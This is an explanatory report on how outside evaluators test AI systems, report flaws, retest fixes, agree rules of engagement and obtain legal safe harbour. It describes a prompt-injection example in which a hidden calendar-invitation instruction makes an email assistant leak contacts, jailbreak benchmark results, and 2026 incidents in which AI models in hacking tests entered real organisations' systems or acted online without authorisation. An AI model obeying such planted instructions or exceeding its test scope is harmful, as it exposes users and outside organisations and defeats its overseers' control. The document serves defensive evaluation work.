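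OpenAI and Anthropic have both accepted this reasoning in practice. Charnock and colleagues report that the two companies gave the UK and US government institutes details such as the architecture of their safeguards, documented vulnerabilities and the scores their filters assigned. Even AL1, which they describe as giving minimal information, includes the design and measured performance of the safety filters. They reason that the EU code expects evaluators to judge whether safeguards work, which is hard without knowing what those safeguards are.

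The argument against giving evaluators more information is that it steers what they test. CSET, in a survey of red-teaming tools, compares the problem to testing a bank vault. A bank worried about burglars gives its red team lockpicks and rope, while one worried about con artists gives it the staff files, so each learns about the threat it already had in mind. Similarly, a developer who describes three filters to an evaluator may get three careful attacks on filters and little else, as one researcher interviewed by Ren and colleagues feared. The developer might also steer the evaluator on purpose, by describing its strongest defence at length.

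Running both a blind test and an informed one seems best. The blind test has to come first because evaluators can't forget design details once they have seen them. In a two-week test of the email assistant, the evaluator might spend three days attacking with no knowledge of the filters, write down what she found, and then receive the details. Her report should separate the two sets of findings. A casual attacker could find the flaws from the first three days, so they are usually more urgent. From the flaws found in the second part, the developer can learn how much the assistant's safety depends on attackers not knowing how the filters work.

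If an evaluation lasts only four or five days, splitting it between informed and blind testing could leave too little time for either. Instead, two people could work in parallel, one informed and one blind, or the developer could skip the blind testing, since the developer can more easily find other people who know nothing about its filters. Neither CSET nor Charnock and colleagues measured how many flaws each kind of tester finds. It would be fairly simple to test this by having similar teams attack the same system under different instructions. Until someone publishes such an experiment, the case for combining the two approaches rests on reasoning.

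### Showing a trade secret without spreading it

Some of the information an evaluator needs is also valuable to competitors or criminals. Suppose the email assistant's filter blocks any message whose suspicion score exceeds a certain threshold. An evaluator needs to know the threshold to assess risk, but an attacker who learned it could adjust messages to score just below it.

An evaluator often needs the answer to a question more than the confidential details behind it. For example, she can submit 1,000 malicious invoices and 1,000 legitimate ones and count how many of each the filter stops, without seeing the threshold. For training data, Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company could disclose the proportion of material with dangerous uses, or let evaluators run controlled searches, without handing over the data itself. A yes-or-no attestation reveals even less, but the evaluator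 then has to trust the company she is supposed to be checking.

Tests of a model's internals can follow the same pattern. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators run any analysis they like through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In one version, the evaluator gets full access to a mock model and mock data, develops a test on them, and sends it to the developer to run on the real model and data.

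It is hard to tell which results are safe to release. A small subset of the weights is unlikely to be much use to a thief, but some harmless-looking calculations on the weights could let someone reconstruct them. Even token scores can reveal a model's size. Casper and colleagues therefore propose letting the developer object to a particular request and have someone adjudicate. The adjudicator's independence would matter, because a developer could otherwise object to any request that looked likely to embarrass it.

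When a test needs unrestricted access, the evaluator can work where the developer keeps the confidential material. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors into nuclear facilities, and to financial auditors, who work under confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules. A developer could provide a secure room and a temporary account that expires automatically, and log every file the evaluator opens. Casper and colleagues argue that such measures could make giving access to an evaluator about as safe as giving it to an employee, and perhaps safer, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. But Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

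A second problem with working on the developer's premises is that the developer may see the evaluator's tests and could then train the model to pass them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) that both sides need privacy, and that people have particularly overlooked the evaluator's. Secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs might eventually protect both. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer where a test can run without either side seeing the other's material, and a zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. Charnock and colleagues think such tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate before companies can rely on them at scale.

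For now, most of the protection has to come from contracts, supervised rooms and restricted interfaces, all of which other industries already use. *Developing a framework for secure third-party access to frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that security concerns not impede evaluations critical to safety. A developer that refuses a request on security grounds should at least have to say which of these methods it considered and why none would work.

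## What evaluators need to tell developers

Suppose the evaluator of the email assistant finds a second flaw. She sends a test account a calendar invitation with an instruction hidden in its description. When the user asks what is on this week, the assistant sometimes emails the user's contact list to the sender. A finding that the engineers can use might contain the following:

| Part of the finding | What she writes |
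|---|---|
| Version and settings | Build 4.2 in the web app, default settings, calendar access on, 3 March |
| Steps to reproduce | Send the attached invitation to a test account, open a new conversation and ask "What's on this week?" |
| Success rate | 6 of 20 attempts; a success means that the contact list left the account |
| Who could exploit it | Anyone who knows the user's email address, with no technical skill |
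| Harm | A stranger gets the names and addresses of the user's contacts |
| Severity | High, because the user sees no warning and can't undo it |
| One case or a class | Three of five rewordings also worked, as did an instruction in a file name |
| Suggested mitigation | Ask the user before sending contacts to anyone |

### Getting the details onto a form

Many reporting forms don't properly capture which version of a model the evaluator tested. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Developers told them that they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it and the reporter's location, which can affect what law applies. Anthropic's Claude, for instance, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through a website, an API and other companies' products. Most of the 12 forms have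 a field only for the model's name, or leave the rest to a free-text box. Several developers also wanted a better way to identify the session, which would let engineers look up the conversation in their own logs even if they can't reproduce the failure.

The forms for reporting flaws range from 7 to 53 fields. The one with 7 is run by OpenAI through the bug-reporting company Bugcrowd. People who report flaws want short forms, but the people who receive the reports want detail. FLARE-AI, the open-source reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues built, has six required fields and up to 30 in all. Early yes-or-no questions, such as whether the flaw has already harmed anyone, determine which other fields appear. Steps to reproduce and statistics are optional. That makes sense for a member of the public who got one alarming reply, but a professional evaluator should always supply both, because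 engineers need them to retest the model.

The tool also accepts problems that an evaluator would not normally call findings. Its designers did not restrict what counts as a flaw, following *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper that Longpre also led. They define a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A user can therefore report a worrying reply without knowing how often it occurs, whereas an evaluator's finding has to include a demonstration.

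If a model produces sexual images of children, evaluators should not attach them to a report, because possessing or submitting them may be a crime. FLARE-AI blocks such reports and directs people to the proper authorities, but few of the other reporting systems offer any guidance.

Evaluators need to explain their severity ratings, because the developer may know things that would change them. The evaluator can see that the assistant leaks contacts, but only the company knows how many customers have switched on calendar access. Academics consulted for FLARE-AI also pointed out that a model's tendency to flatter users may look minor in one conversation but be serious across a society. Longpre and colleagues responded by separating severity for individuals from severity for society.

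How much the developer has to repair depends partly on whether the flaw is a single case or one of a class. In an analysis of a red-teaming competition, NIST found families of attacks that often worked across different scenarios and models. Attacks that succeeded against the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way round. If the invitation works on the assistant's most robust model, the developer should also check any less robust models it sells.

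The suggested mitigation is the part of a report that an outside evaluator is least equipped to write. Some academics told Longpre and colleagues that a reporter may be unable to tell whether training data or a system prompt caused a flaw, especially in a closed system. The evaluator can still suggest a fix that doesn't depend on the cause. For example, if the assistant asks the user before sending contacts to anyone, the user has a chance to stop the leak whether the fault lies in the model's training or in the calendar software.

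### Reproducing a failure that happens at random

The software that runs a language model usually picks each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. The same invitation can therefore produce a harmless summary in one attempt and a leak in the next, even if nothing has changed.

Engineers are used to stricter standards for reproducing bugs. *AIFaultBench* (2026), a benchmark of real faults in AI software, fixed the random seeds (the starting numbers that determine the random draws) and counted a bug as reproduced only if it appeared in all three runs. Without fixed seeds, an attack that works 30% of the time would pass such a test in 2.7% of cases (0.3³). Fixing the seed can help an engineer replay one conversation, but customers' conversations will use other seeds.

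Exact replay may not be possible. *SoK* (2025), a study that compares prompt attacks and defences, notes that researchers can replay results on a model they run themselves if they keep the hardware and software the same. Its test framework treats a result on a company's hosted model as a measurement at a particular time. For each test, it logs the prompts, replies, settings, number of queries, timestamps and decisions about which replies counted as failures. An evaluator who keeps a similar log can at least show an engineer what happened when the test was run.

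An evaluator who reports reproducing an attack is making a claim about how often it succeeds. Six successes in 20 attempts give an estimated success rate of 30%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 54%. An engineer who gets 3 successes in 20 has therefore not contradicted the evaluator. An engineer who gets none should suspect a difference in model version or settings, because an attack with a true success rate of 30% would fail 20 times in a row less than once in a thousand tests (0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.0008).

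Some developers set a minimum success rate for reported attacks. Under OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws, an attack in which someone else's text hijacks a user's AI agent must be reproducible at least 50% of the time. Any such threshold also needs to specify the number of attempts. An attack with a true rate of exactly 50% would succeed fewer than 10 times in 20 in about 41% of tests, so an honest reporter could easily miss out through bad luck. A short run of successes isn't conclusive either. By the exact method in *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a study of defences against such attacks, the 95% confidence interval for five successes in five attempts still includes rates below 50%, while the interval for six out of six does not.

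A bounty programme has to sort reports from strangers, and requiring a high success rate saves its staff from chasing flukes, but that threshold is a poor measure of risk. If a malicious invitation obtains a user's contact list 30% of the time, an attacker who sends it to 1,000 users would get about 300 lists. A paid evaluator should report findings like this even if a bounty programme would reject them.

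The phrase "success rate" can mislead because people use it for both the share of attempts that work and the share of goals an attacker reaches within some number of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%. For the first, researchers had picked the most promising of 392 replies to each request, while for the second they had generated only one. An attack with a 1% chance of working on each attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The comparison therefore couldn't show which attack was better, and a developer who read only the two percentages might fix the wrong weakness first.

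Chouldechova and colleagues also reran part of that study on two Llama 2 models. The average success rate for a single attempt stayed at about 20% under most settings. The chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with the temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. An average over all requests would hide this, so the evaluator should give the results for each prompt.

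She also has to explain how she decided that an attempt had succeeded. For the invitation she can check whether an email left the account, but harmful text is harder to judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models. One attack translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded in 96.0% of cases when success meant that the reply contained no phrase from a list of refusals. When another language model judged whether replies were specific and convincing, the figure was 2.7%. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the replies from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. They had no independent labels to check the language model's judgments against, so 2.7% may be wrong too. But a developer who received only the 96.0% figure could spend weeks on a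 minor flaw.

### Retesting after a fix

The developer changes the assistant, and the evaluator sends the invitation another 20 times without success. If the change had made no difference, there would be only about a 1% chance that all six successes would fall in the first 20 of the 40 attempts, so she can be fairly confident that the change helped.

Whether it removed the flaw is another matter. If an attack succeeds at a rate *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce such a clean result at least 5% of the time is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which statisticians call a one-sided 95% upper bound. For 20 attempts it is about 14%. For larger numbers it is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts:

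| Attempts without a success | Upper bound on the true rate | Chance of catching a flaw with a 1% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 18% |
| 50 | 6% | 39% |
| 100 | 3% | 63% |
| 300 | 1% | 95% |

A claim that a problem is "fixed" should therefore include a number, such as "no successes in 300 attempts, so probably below 1%". Even 1% may be too high, because at that rate an attacker who sent the invitation to 50 employees of one company would have about a 39% chance of getting at least one contact list.

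A model that refuses a harmful request once can still comply when the same request is repeated. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 once each, without any trick, and none succeeded by any of their three judging methods. They then sent each request 100 times with the same wording. Their stricter language-model judge counted at least one success for half of the requests, and the search for refusal phrases counted at least one for all of them. Some of the replies were incoherent or off the subject, and Llama 2 is an old model, so the figures are weak evidence about current products. But for any system whose answers vary randomly, more attempts mean more chances of a harmful reply.

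Three hundred attempts take little effort if a program can send the invitations and check the outgoing mail, but they would be unreasonable if each one needs an hour of conversation with a human tester. The evaluator and developer have to weigh the effort against the harm. A leak of private contacts seems worth 300 attempts, while 20 might be enough for an occasional rude reply.

Judging errors can also distort the retest. If an automated judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, it will report about six successes in 300 attempts even after a perfect repair, and the developer might keep trying to fix a flaw that no longer exists. Missed successes make the bound too low. If the judge misses one real success in five, a clean run of 300 attempts supports a bound of about 1.25%, not 1%.

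The judge's errors may also change when the model does. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and a judge labels 80% of each system's replies correctly. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, one appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%. A mitigation that changes how an assistant words its refusals could similarly make the failure rate appear to fall when it hasn't, so someone should read at least a sample of the replies from before and after the mitigation. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, three people independently checked a subset of the automated judge's labels and settled disagreements by majority vote.

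### Keeping some test cases back

The figures in the table also depend on what the evaluator repeats. If she sends one invitation 300 times, she learns only about that invitation, not about the rewritten versions an attacker could send.

This matters most when the developer repairs the flaw by training the model on the prompts she reported. The training makes the model less likely to obey similar texts, but it might learn to ignore all instructions in invitations, or it might equally learn to ignore only invitations that contain the phrase "contact list", because every reported example contained it. Both versions would pass a retest on the reported prompts, but the second would still leak contacts if an attacker wrote "everyone I email" instead.

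The evaluator can detect this with *held-back variants*, versions of the attack that she doesn't give the developer before the retest. Suppose she writes 40 versions of the invitation, picks 20 at random for her report and keeps the rest. After the repair, none of the 20 reported versions work, but 5 of the 20 held-back versions do. If the repair had worked equally well on both groups, all five successes would have fallen among the held-back versions only about 2% of the time. Most likely, the model learned the reported versions but still has the flaw.

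The random choice is important. If she had kept back her strongest attacks, they might have succeeded more often just because they were stronger. She could also add a few versions that differ more, with the instruction in another language or in a file name, to see how broadly the repair works. CSET suggests measuring how many characters or words differ between the prompts that defeat different versions of a model. If any wording used to work and she now has to rewrite half the invitation, the repair has helped, even if it isn't complete.

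A developer might fairly object that an evaluator who holds back prompts for a retest is withholding evidence of a flaw that could hurt its customers. She can meet most of this objection by describing the whole class of prompts in her report and holding back only particular wordings, which she hands over after the retest. She will then need new wordings for the next retest. She may need them even if she hands over nothing, because a developer that hosts the model can usually read the prompts she sends. The old prompts remain useful for checking that a later update hasn't brought the flaw back.

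The case for held-back variants rests on reasoning about how models learn, not on a known case of a developer passing a retest this way. NIST describes models as increasingly robust to known, fixed attacks and calls this a key challenge for benchmarking. Developers training on published attacks could explain this, but so could models becoming safer in general. Held-back variants let evaluators check, with little effort, which explanation applies to a particular flaw.

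### The DEF CON exercise of 2024

In August 2024, hackers at the DEF CON conference tried out a structured form of flaw reporting on OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, paired with WildGuard, a second model meant to filter out harmful requests and replies. CSET (2024) contrasts the event with the previous year's contest, where participants looked for single prompts that made any of several models misbehave. Participants in 2024 had to show that OLMo significantly violated its *model card*, the document in which a developer describes what a model should and shouldn't do, and prove that their prompts were statistically likely to cause the failure.

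*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-day event in which 495 participants submitted 200 reports and received $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. The organisers had deliberately filled OLMo's model card with claims the model could not meet. A panel from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, judged whether each reported flaw was important, was supported by the evidence and contradicted the model card.

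One claim on the card was that OLMo would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. Refuting a claim like this takes a fair amount of data. Suppose a participant asked 20 such questions and OLMo answered two. The observed refusal rate would be 90%, but a model that refused exactly 95% of the time would still answer two or more of the 20 about 26% of the time. Ten answers to 100 questions would be much better evidence against the claim, since the same model would answer ten or more only about 3% of the time.

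An apparent violation for one group could still mislead if the participant had run the same test on 50 groups and reported only the worst result. Even if the model met its target for every group, there would be about a three-in-four chance of at least one apparent violation. The organisers guarded against this by recording every prompt and reply. Spot checks of these records turned up several reports whose arguments did not match their data.

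Most participants arrived with a different idea of what they should report. One security engineer submitted a series of single prompts that got past the filter, and was frustrated when the panel refused to accept them as evidence of a systematic flaw. The panel then offered $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a demonstration of more general failure. This kept people participating, but it also encouraged them to mass-produce single jailbreaks, so the panel stopped paying for those at the end of the first day. The engineer was frustrated again, but after several conversations with the judges he produced broader demonstrations. He finished with $2,350, including a prize for the greatest body of work.

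In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, research fellow Colin Shea-Blymyer describes a similar change of approach. He started with a jailbreak that switched between languages. On the second day he noticed that OLMo's model card did not mention legal advice, and asked the model to summarise laws that did not exist. It readily described an invented "AI Sanitation Bill" for Nevada. He submitted eight prompts with detailed statistics on each, and a judge replied that the finding had great potential but needed 20 different prompts. He wrote 12 more and won the prize for the best single submission. The first eight prompts had already shown that the model invented laws, but the other 12 made it much less likely that the result was due to a few unlucky wordings.

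This kind of feedback improved the reports but took a lot of work. McGregor and colleagues compare judging a report to a small scientific peer review. At half an hour each, 200 reports would take 100 hours. The panel therefore started with quick checks and gave a full review only to reports that passed them. It returned most submissions at the first stage, usually because they showed a single example of a failure the developer already knew about. CSET reports that the judges still worked nonstop through the weekend. The software gave participants no way to label each reply as safe or unsafe, so they had to explain their labels in free text. McGregor and colleagues consider a labeling tool the most valuable feature to add.

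The judges also needed specialist knowledge for some decisions, such as whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance. They had trouble with replies in Japanese and Korean, so the organisers began to require submissions in English. This was understandable given how little time they had, but it excluded attacks like the one that had earned Shea-Blymyer his first reward. A company that sells a model worldwide could not reasonably exclude such attacks.

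From the reports, the panel also discovered that the organisers had connected WildGuard more permissively than expected. When the filter detected a harmful request, the software prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, rather than inserting a refusal directly, which made jailbreaks easier. The participants did not know this, so they could not say whether they had beaten the model, the filter or the connection between them. A precise description of the version and settings would have helped both sides.

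The exercise is good evidence that people with no experience of this kind of reporting can learn it within two days if someone explains what is missing. It is weaker evidence that structured reports lead to better repairs, because McGregor and colleagues include members of the developer's own team and had no comparison group reporting in the usual way. The repairs made during the event were changes to the model card, which now warned readers not to treat OLMo's answers as a substitute for professional advice. The model would presumably still have summarised the AI Sanitation Bill for anyone who hadn't read the card. McGregor and colleagues expect the new warning to reduce harm substantially among responsible users, and expect later versions of OLMo and WildGuard to benefit from the reports, but they did not measure either effect.

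## Agreeing the rules before a test and protecting the testers

The hackers who attacked OLMo at DEF CON had the organisers' permission and could ask a judge when they were unsure what counted. An evaluator who tests a commercial product has to settle permission and what counts with the developer before starting. Cybersecurity specialists call this agreement the *rules of engagement*. According to Sinha and colleagues, testers and their host (the organisation whose systems they attack) use it to define a test's scope, threat model, limits and legal terms.

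### What the rules settle

The *scope* lists what the evaluator may attack and how. For the email assistant, it might cover the model, the attachment reader and the calendar connection. *Forbidden targets*, the systems she can reach but must not attack, need their own list. For example, the assistant's mail server may also carry real customers' messages, and an attack that crashed it would hurt people uninvolved in the test. The *threat model* describes the attacker she imitates. A stranger who can only send emails would try different things from a dismissed employee who still has a password.

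The rules also name *contacts* on each side who will answer the phone during the test, so that if the security department notices a burst of strange invitations at night, it can quickly find out whether they come from the evaluator or a criminal. *Stop conditions* determine when the evaluator must stop and who can let her resume. Rules on *data handling* cover what she does with any private messages she finds and how long she keeps her logs. *Reporting dates* apply to both sides, since the evaluator needs a reply as much as the developer needs the findings.

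*Legal authority* means written permission from someone entitled to give it. Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in many countries, even if the intruder means well. A developer can give permission only for systems it controls, so if the assistant runs on rented servers, the evaluator may also need the consent of the company that owns them.

The rules also affect the results. Sinha and colleagues point out that they favour certain risks, methods and kinds of expertise, so readers of the evaluator's report need to know what the rules left out.

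Sinha and colleagues also set out what the host and the red team owe each other:

| The host's duties | The red team's duties |
|---|---|
| Define the scope, the likely attackers, the desired outcomes and the evidence it needs for repairs | Use past experience to improve the rules, then follow them and put the host's goals first |
| Give reasonable legal protection to good-faith testing | Test in good faith and stay within the agreed bounds |
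| Set a disclosure policy that allows publication after a grace period | Report flaws in the way the policy requires |
| Decide who will coordinate disclosure, and keep the red team informed | Coordinate it if asked to, and otherwise consider asking how it is going |

Most of these duties depend on the other side fulfilling its own. For example, an evaluator can hardly stay within bounds that nobody has set. Sinha and colleagues apply the same idea to reporting: the red team demonstrates a flaw and argues fairly for its importance, and the host works with the red team on a mitigation.

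The duty to put the host's goals first suits a hired contractor better than a government institute or a nonprofit, which may be testing on the public's behalf. The table also has no row for checking the test environment, which turned out to be a serious gap in 2026.

### The misconfigured tests of 2026

Irregular, a company in Tel Aviv, tests how well AI models can hack. In some of its tests, a model has to break into a fictional company's simulated computers and retrieve hidden information. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached the systems of real organisations during such tests.

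Anthropic was the first of the four to disclose this. OpenAI had announced on 21 July that its models had escaped from a different test, so on 23 July Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs and halted its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had identified six runs in which Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July, but when it told the public on 30 July it had reached only two of the organisations, neither of which had noticed anything.

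Irregular had supplied the test environments. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and reports that neither company knew about the connection until the review.

The other developers describe the cause differently. OpenAI blamed a misconfigured environment in a test that Irregular was running, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). Meta's spokesperson said on 5 August that Irregular had misconfigured the test and had later notified Meta (Griffin and Metz, *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*). Google confirmed only on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Its head of security engineering said that Google had made sure the companies knew and had worked with the testing partner to adjust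 its procedures (Xinhua, *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test*, 2026).

Irregular warned Google at the end of July, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Google informed federal authorities but told the public only weeks later, after the newspaper contacted it. Google argued that it didn't need to tell the public earlier because Gemini had caused no harm and had stopped each time it recognised a real company.

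Irregular said that the four companies' cases were one issue and that it had told the relevant developers in late July (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). The second claim can't be quite right for Anthropic, which says it alerted Irregular. Most likely, Anthropic's warning led Irregular to look at its other customers' tests. Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it disabled the evaluation and reviewed its logs after working with one customer on the problem.

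It is less clear who should have caught the mistake. Irregular accepts responsibility for one part of it, because its engineers chose the fictional company's name and their usual background check missed a little-known real domain with the same name. But neither Irregular nor Anthropic says who was supposed to check the internet connection. Anthropic says only that careful validation beforehand would have helped and that both companies could have reviewed the logs more thoroughly. METR may be able to say more, since its agreement with Anthropic lets it investigate the incidents and hear confidential information from employees.

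Checking the logs afterwards was a poor substitute for checking the machines. Irregular puts the incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. At that rate, someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen logs would have had less than a one-in-ten chance of finding one. The logs of a hacking test are also full of suspicious activity by design. Turnaround is also short, typically 48 to 72 hours for at least thousands of simulations.

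Good evidence supports calling Anthropic's case a communication failure. Irregular plans to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers "to prevent future misunderstandings", though it doesn't call the incident itself a misunderstanding. Neither company explains who misunderstood what. Perhaps Anthropic assumed the machines were offline while someone at Irregular thought the test needed a connection, as some realistic tests do. But Irregular calls the access unintentional, which sounds more like a wrong setting that nobody noticed. Written rules would have helped with a wrong setting only if someone had checked the machines against them.

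For the other three developers, the evidence supports only a misconfiguration. Constantin says OpenAI spoke of a misunderstanding, but the passage Willison quotes mentions only the misconfigured environment.

Even when testers know a model is online, the test needs a clear limit on what the model can do with the connection. In a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, the testers had deliberately given a Claude model internet access, and it took actions online that nobody had authorised.

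### Sample rules for testing an AI agent

A human penetration tester can read the contract and phone the client if a target looks wrong, but an AI model conducting the attack has only the information in its prompt and environment. Anthropic's prompt set no limits on where Claude could look for the hidden information, and the false statement about the internet made it more likely to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

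In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it now wants evaluators to state such limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts about the environment. It has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to several other practices. Evaluators should keep the environment offline by default and verify this before every evaluation. They should confirm that the task is solvable, because models that can't reach their target tend to look for another one. They should also run a live monitor that alerts a person and ends the exercise if the model goes out of scope.

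These are sensible requirements, but most of the work falls on the evaluator. A fair agreement would also bind the developer. For the email assistant, it might read as follows:

| Subject | Clause |
|---|---|
| Scope | The evaluator may attack build 4.2 of the assistant, its attachment reader and its calendar connection, using the ten test accounts only. |
| Forbidden targets | She will not attack customers, employees or other companies' systems. |
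| Threat model | She will act as a stranger who knows a user's email address but has no password. |
| Environment | The developer will block all mail from the test accounts to any other address. The evaluator will test the block each morning and record the result. |
| Contacts | Each side will name a person and a deputy who can answer the phone within 15 minutes during testing. |
| Stopping | Either side may stop the test. The evaluator will stop at once if a message gets past the block, and will resume only when both contacts agree in writing. |
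| Outsiders | If the test affects another organisation, the developer will inform it within 24 hours. |
| Data | If the evaluator finds a real person's data, she will stop reading, report it the same day and keep no copy. She will delete her logs 90 days after the retest. |
| Reporting | She will report urgent flaws within 24 hours and all others within ten working days of the test. The developer will answer each finding within ten working days. |
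| Legal protection | The developer authorises this work and will not sue the evaluator or suspend her accounts for anything she does within these rules. It will get any consent she needs from its hosting company. |

Under the environment clause, one side sets up the test environment and the other checks it, so a mistake goes unnoticed only if both miss it. The clause also relies on the mail server, rather than an instruction to the assistant, to stop emails to strangers. Such an instruction would spoil the test, because the evaluator wants to know whether the assistant will write to them.

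The legal clause is still a little harsh on honest mistakes. If the evaluator mistypes an address and her malicious invitation reaches a customer, she breaks the rules and loses her protection. A better version might also cover accidents she reports promptly, so that she has no reason to hide them.

### Testers without an invitation

A student who wants to study the email assistant after its release has no such agreement, only the terms of service she accepted when she opened her account. The terms require her to follow a usage policy, which may forbid the outputs she wants to study, such as malware or hate speech. If she asks for them anyway, the company can close her account or take legal action.

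Shayne Longpre, who later led the work on FLARE-AI, had already examined this problem with a group of researchers and lawyers. Their paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), found that leading AI companies' terms prohibited independent evaluation of most sensitive flaws. Companies had also suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or any chance to appeal. A ban can end more than one project, because a researcher may need the same model for her other work. She also can't easily study the model without an account, because a chatbot's replies are visible only to the user and the company, whereas people can read public social media posts without the platform's help.

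US law adds to the uncertainty. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. Breaking a website's terms is not automatically a crime, but researchers may not want to risk prosecution to find out when it is. Since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to charge people under the act for good-faith security research, as CyberScoop reports. The policy doesn't prevent companies from suing. It also applies to security flaws, and it is doubtful whether a chatbot's encouragement of self-harm counts as one. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) notes that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but had not done the same for AI safety research.

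US copyright law may also matter, because it restricts breaking the technical locks that protect copyrighted works, including software. A researcher who gets around a model's safeguards could face the argument that those safeguards are such locks.

Longpre and colleagues report that these fears lead some researchers to wait and see what happens to others before they start. They also describe researchers who choose milder subjects, such as attacks that produce text instead of disturbing images, or who share their results only with close contacts. If this is common, developers hear least about the most important flaws. But the observations come from informal discussions among Longpre's group and their colleagues, who had a personal stake in better protection. They are credible evidence that people were afraid, but they can't be used to estimate how many projects a developer's terms have stopped.

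### The safe harbour proposal

A *safe harbour* is a developer's promise not to sue or ban people who test its systems in good faith. Longpre and colleagues want developers to offer both a legal and a technical safe harbour. The legal one would protect researchers from lawsuits if they follow the developer's vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets out how outsiders may test its systems and report flaws. The technical one would protect their accounts. Without it, a student who was safe from lawsuits could still lose her account because an automated filter flagged her requests for malware.

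Longpre and colleagues start from the Justice Department's definition of good faith. Under that definition, a researcher must be testing for, investigating or correcting a flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use what she learns mainly to promote security or safety. They extend the definition from security flaws to any unwanted behaviour that a company's usage policy normally forbids.

Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to protect researchers' accounts. A developer could let trusted universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance, or it could give suspended researchers a clear way to appeal. Some developers already run access programmes for researchers, but the company chooses whom to admit. Longpre and colleagues report that applicants without connections may never hear back.

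A developer might well object that criminals would claim to be researchers. HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for other companies, deals with this in its standard safe harbour by excluding research done for extortion and advising researchers to ask before trying anything borderline. A developer can also look at what the person did, such as whether she made the assistant leak contacts from her own test account and reported it the next day, or collected the contacts of 1,000 strangers.

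This answer is convincing for lawsuits, because a developer has time to examine the evidence before it sues. It is less convincing for account bans, which often have to be quick to prevent harm. Approving researchers in advance would help, but it favours people at well-known institutions and would give criminals a good reason to steal an approved account. Anyone can appeal a ban, but a researcher could lose weeks of work while waiting for the result.

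Someone also has to decide what counts as good faith. Longpre and colleagues argue that the company should not have sole discretion, which seems right, since a company is a poor judge of the motives of a researcher who has just embarrassed it. HackerOne refers disagreements to common best practices in security research but does not name anyone to apply them.

Developers may also worry that a researcher will publish a working attack before anyone has fixed the flaw, or reveal private data that the model gave her. The legal promise reduces this risk because it applies only to people who follow the disclosure policy, which can require them to report privately first. Threatening bans may increase the risk, since a student who expects to lose her account if she contacts the developer could post the attack anonymously instead.

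### Who has adopted such terms

Progress has been slow, at least in public. In 2025 Sinha and colleagues wrote that the usage policies of leading model providers still often gave no protection to good-faith security research. OpenAI invites hackers acting in good faith to report vulnerabilities and rewards some of them through its bug bounty. Researchers still have to check the detailed rules of each programme for a promise not to sue, because an invitation to report is not itself such a promise.

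IBM's safe harbour policy, issued in February 2025, protects good-faith testing for a "security flaw or vulnerability" (IBM, 2025). That would probably include the hidden line in the invoice but might not include a chatbot that invents laws. The policy also requires researchers to avoid harming individuals, the public or IBM, and a cautious researcher might wonder whether an embarrassing report would count as harm to IBM. The Justice Department's definition does not mention harm to the company.

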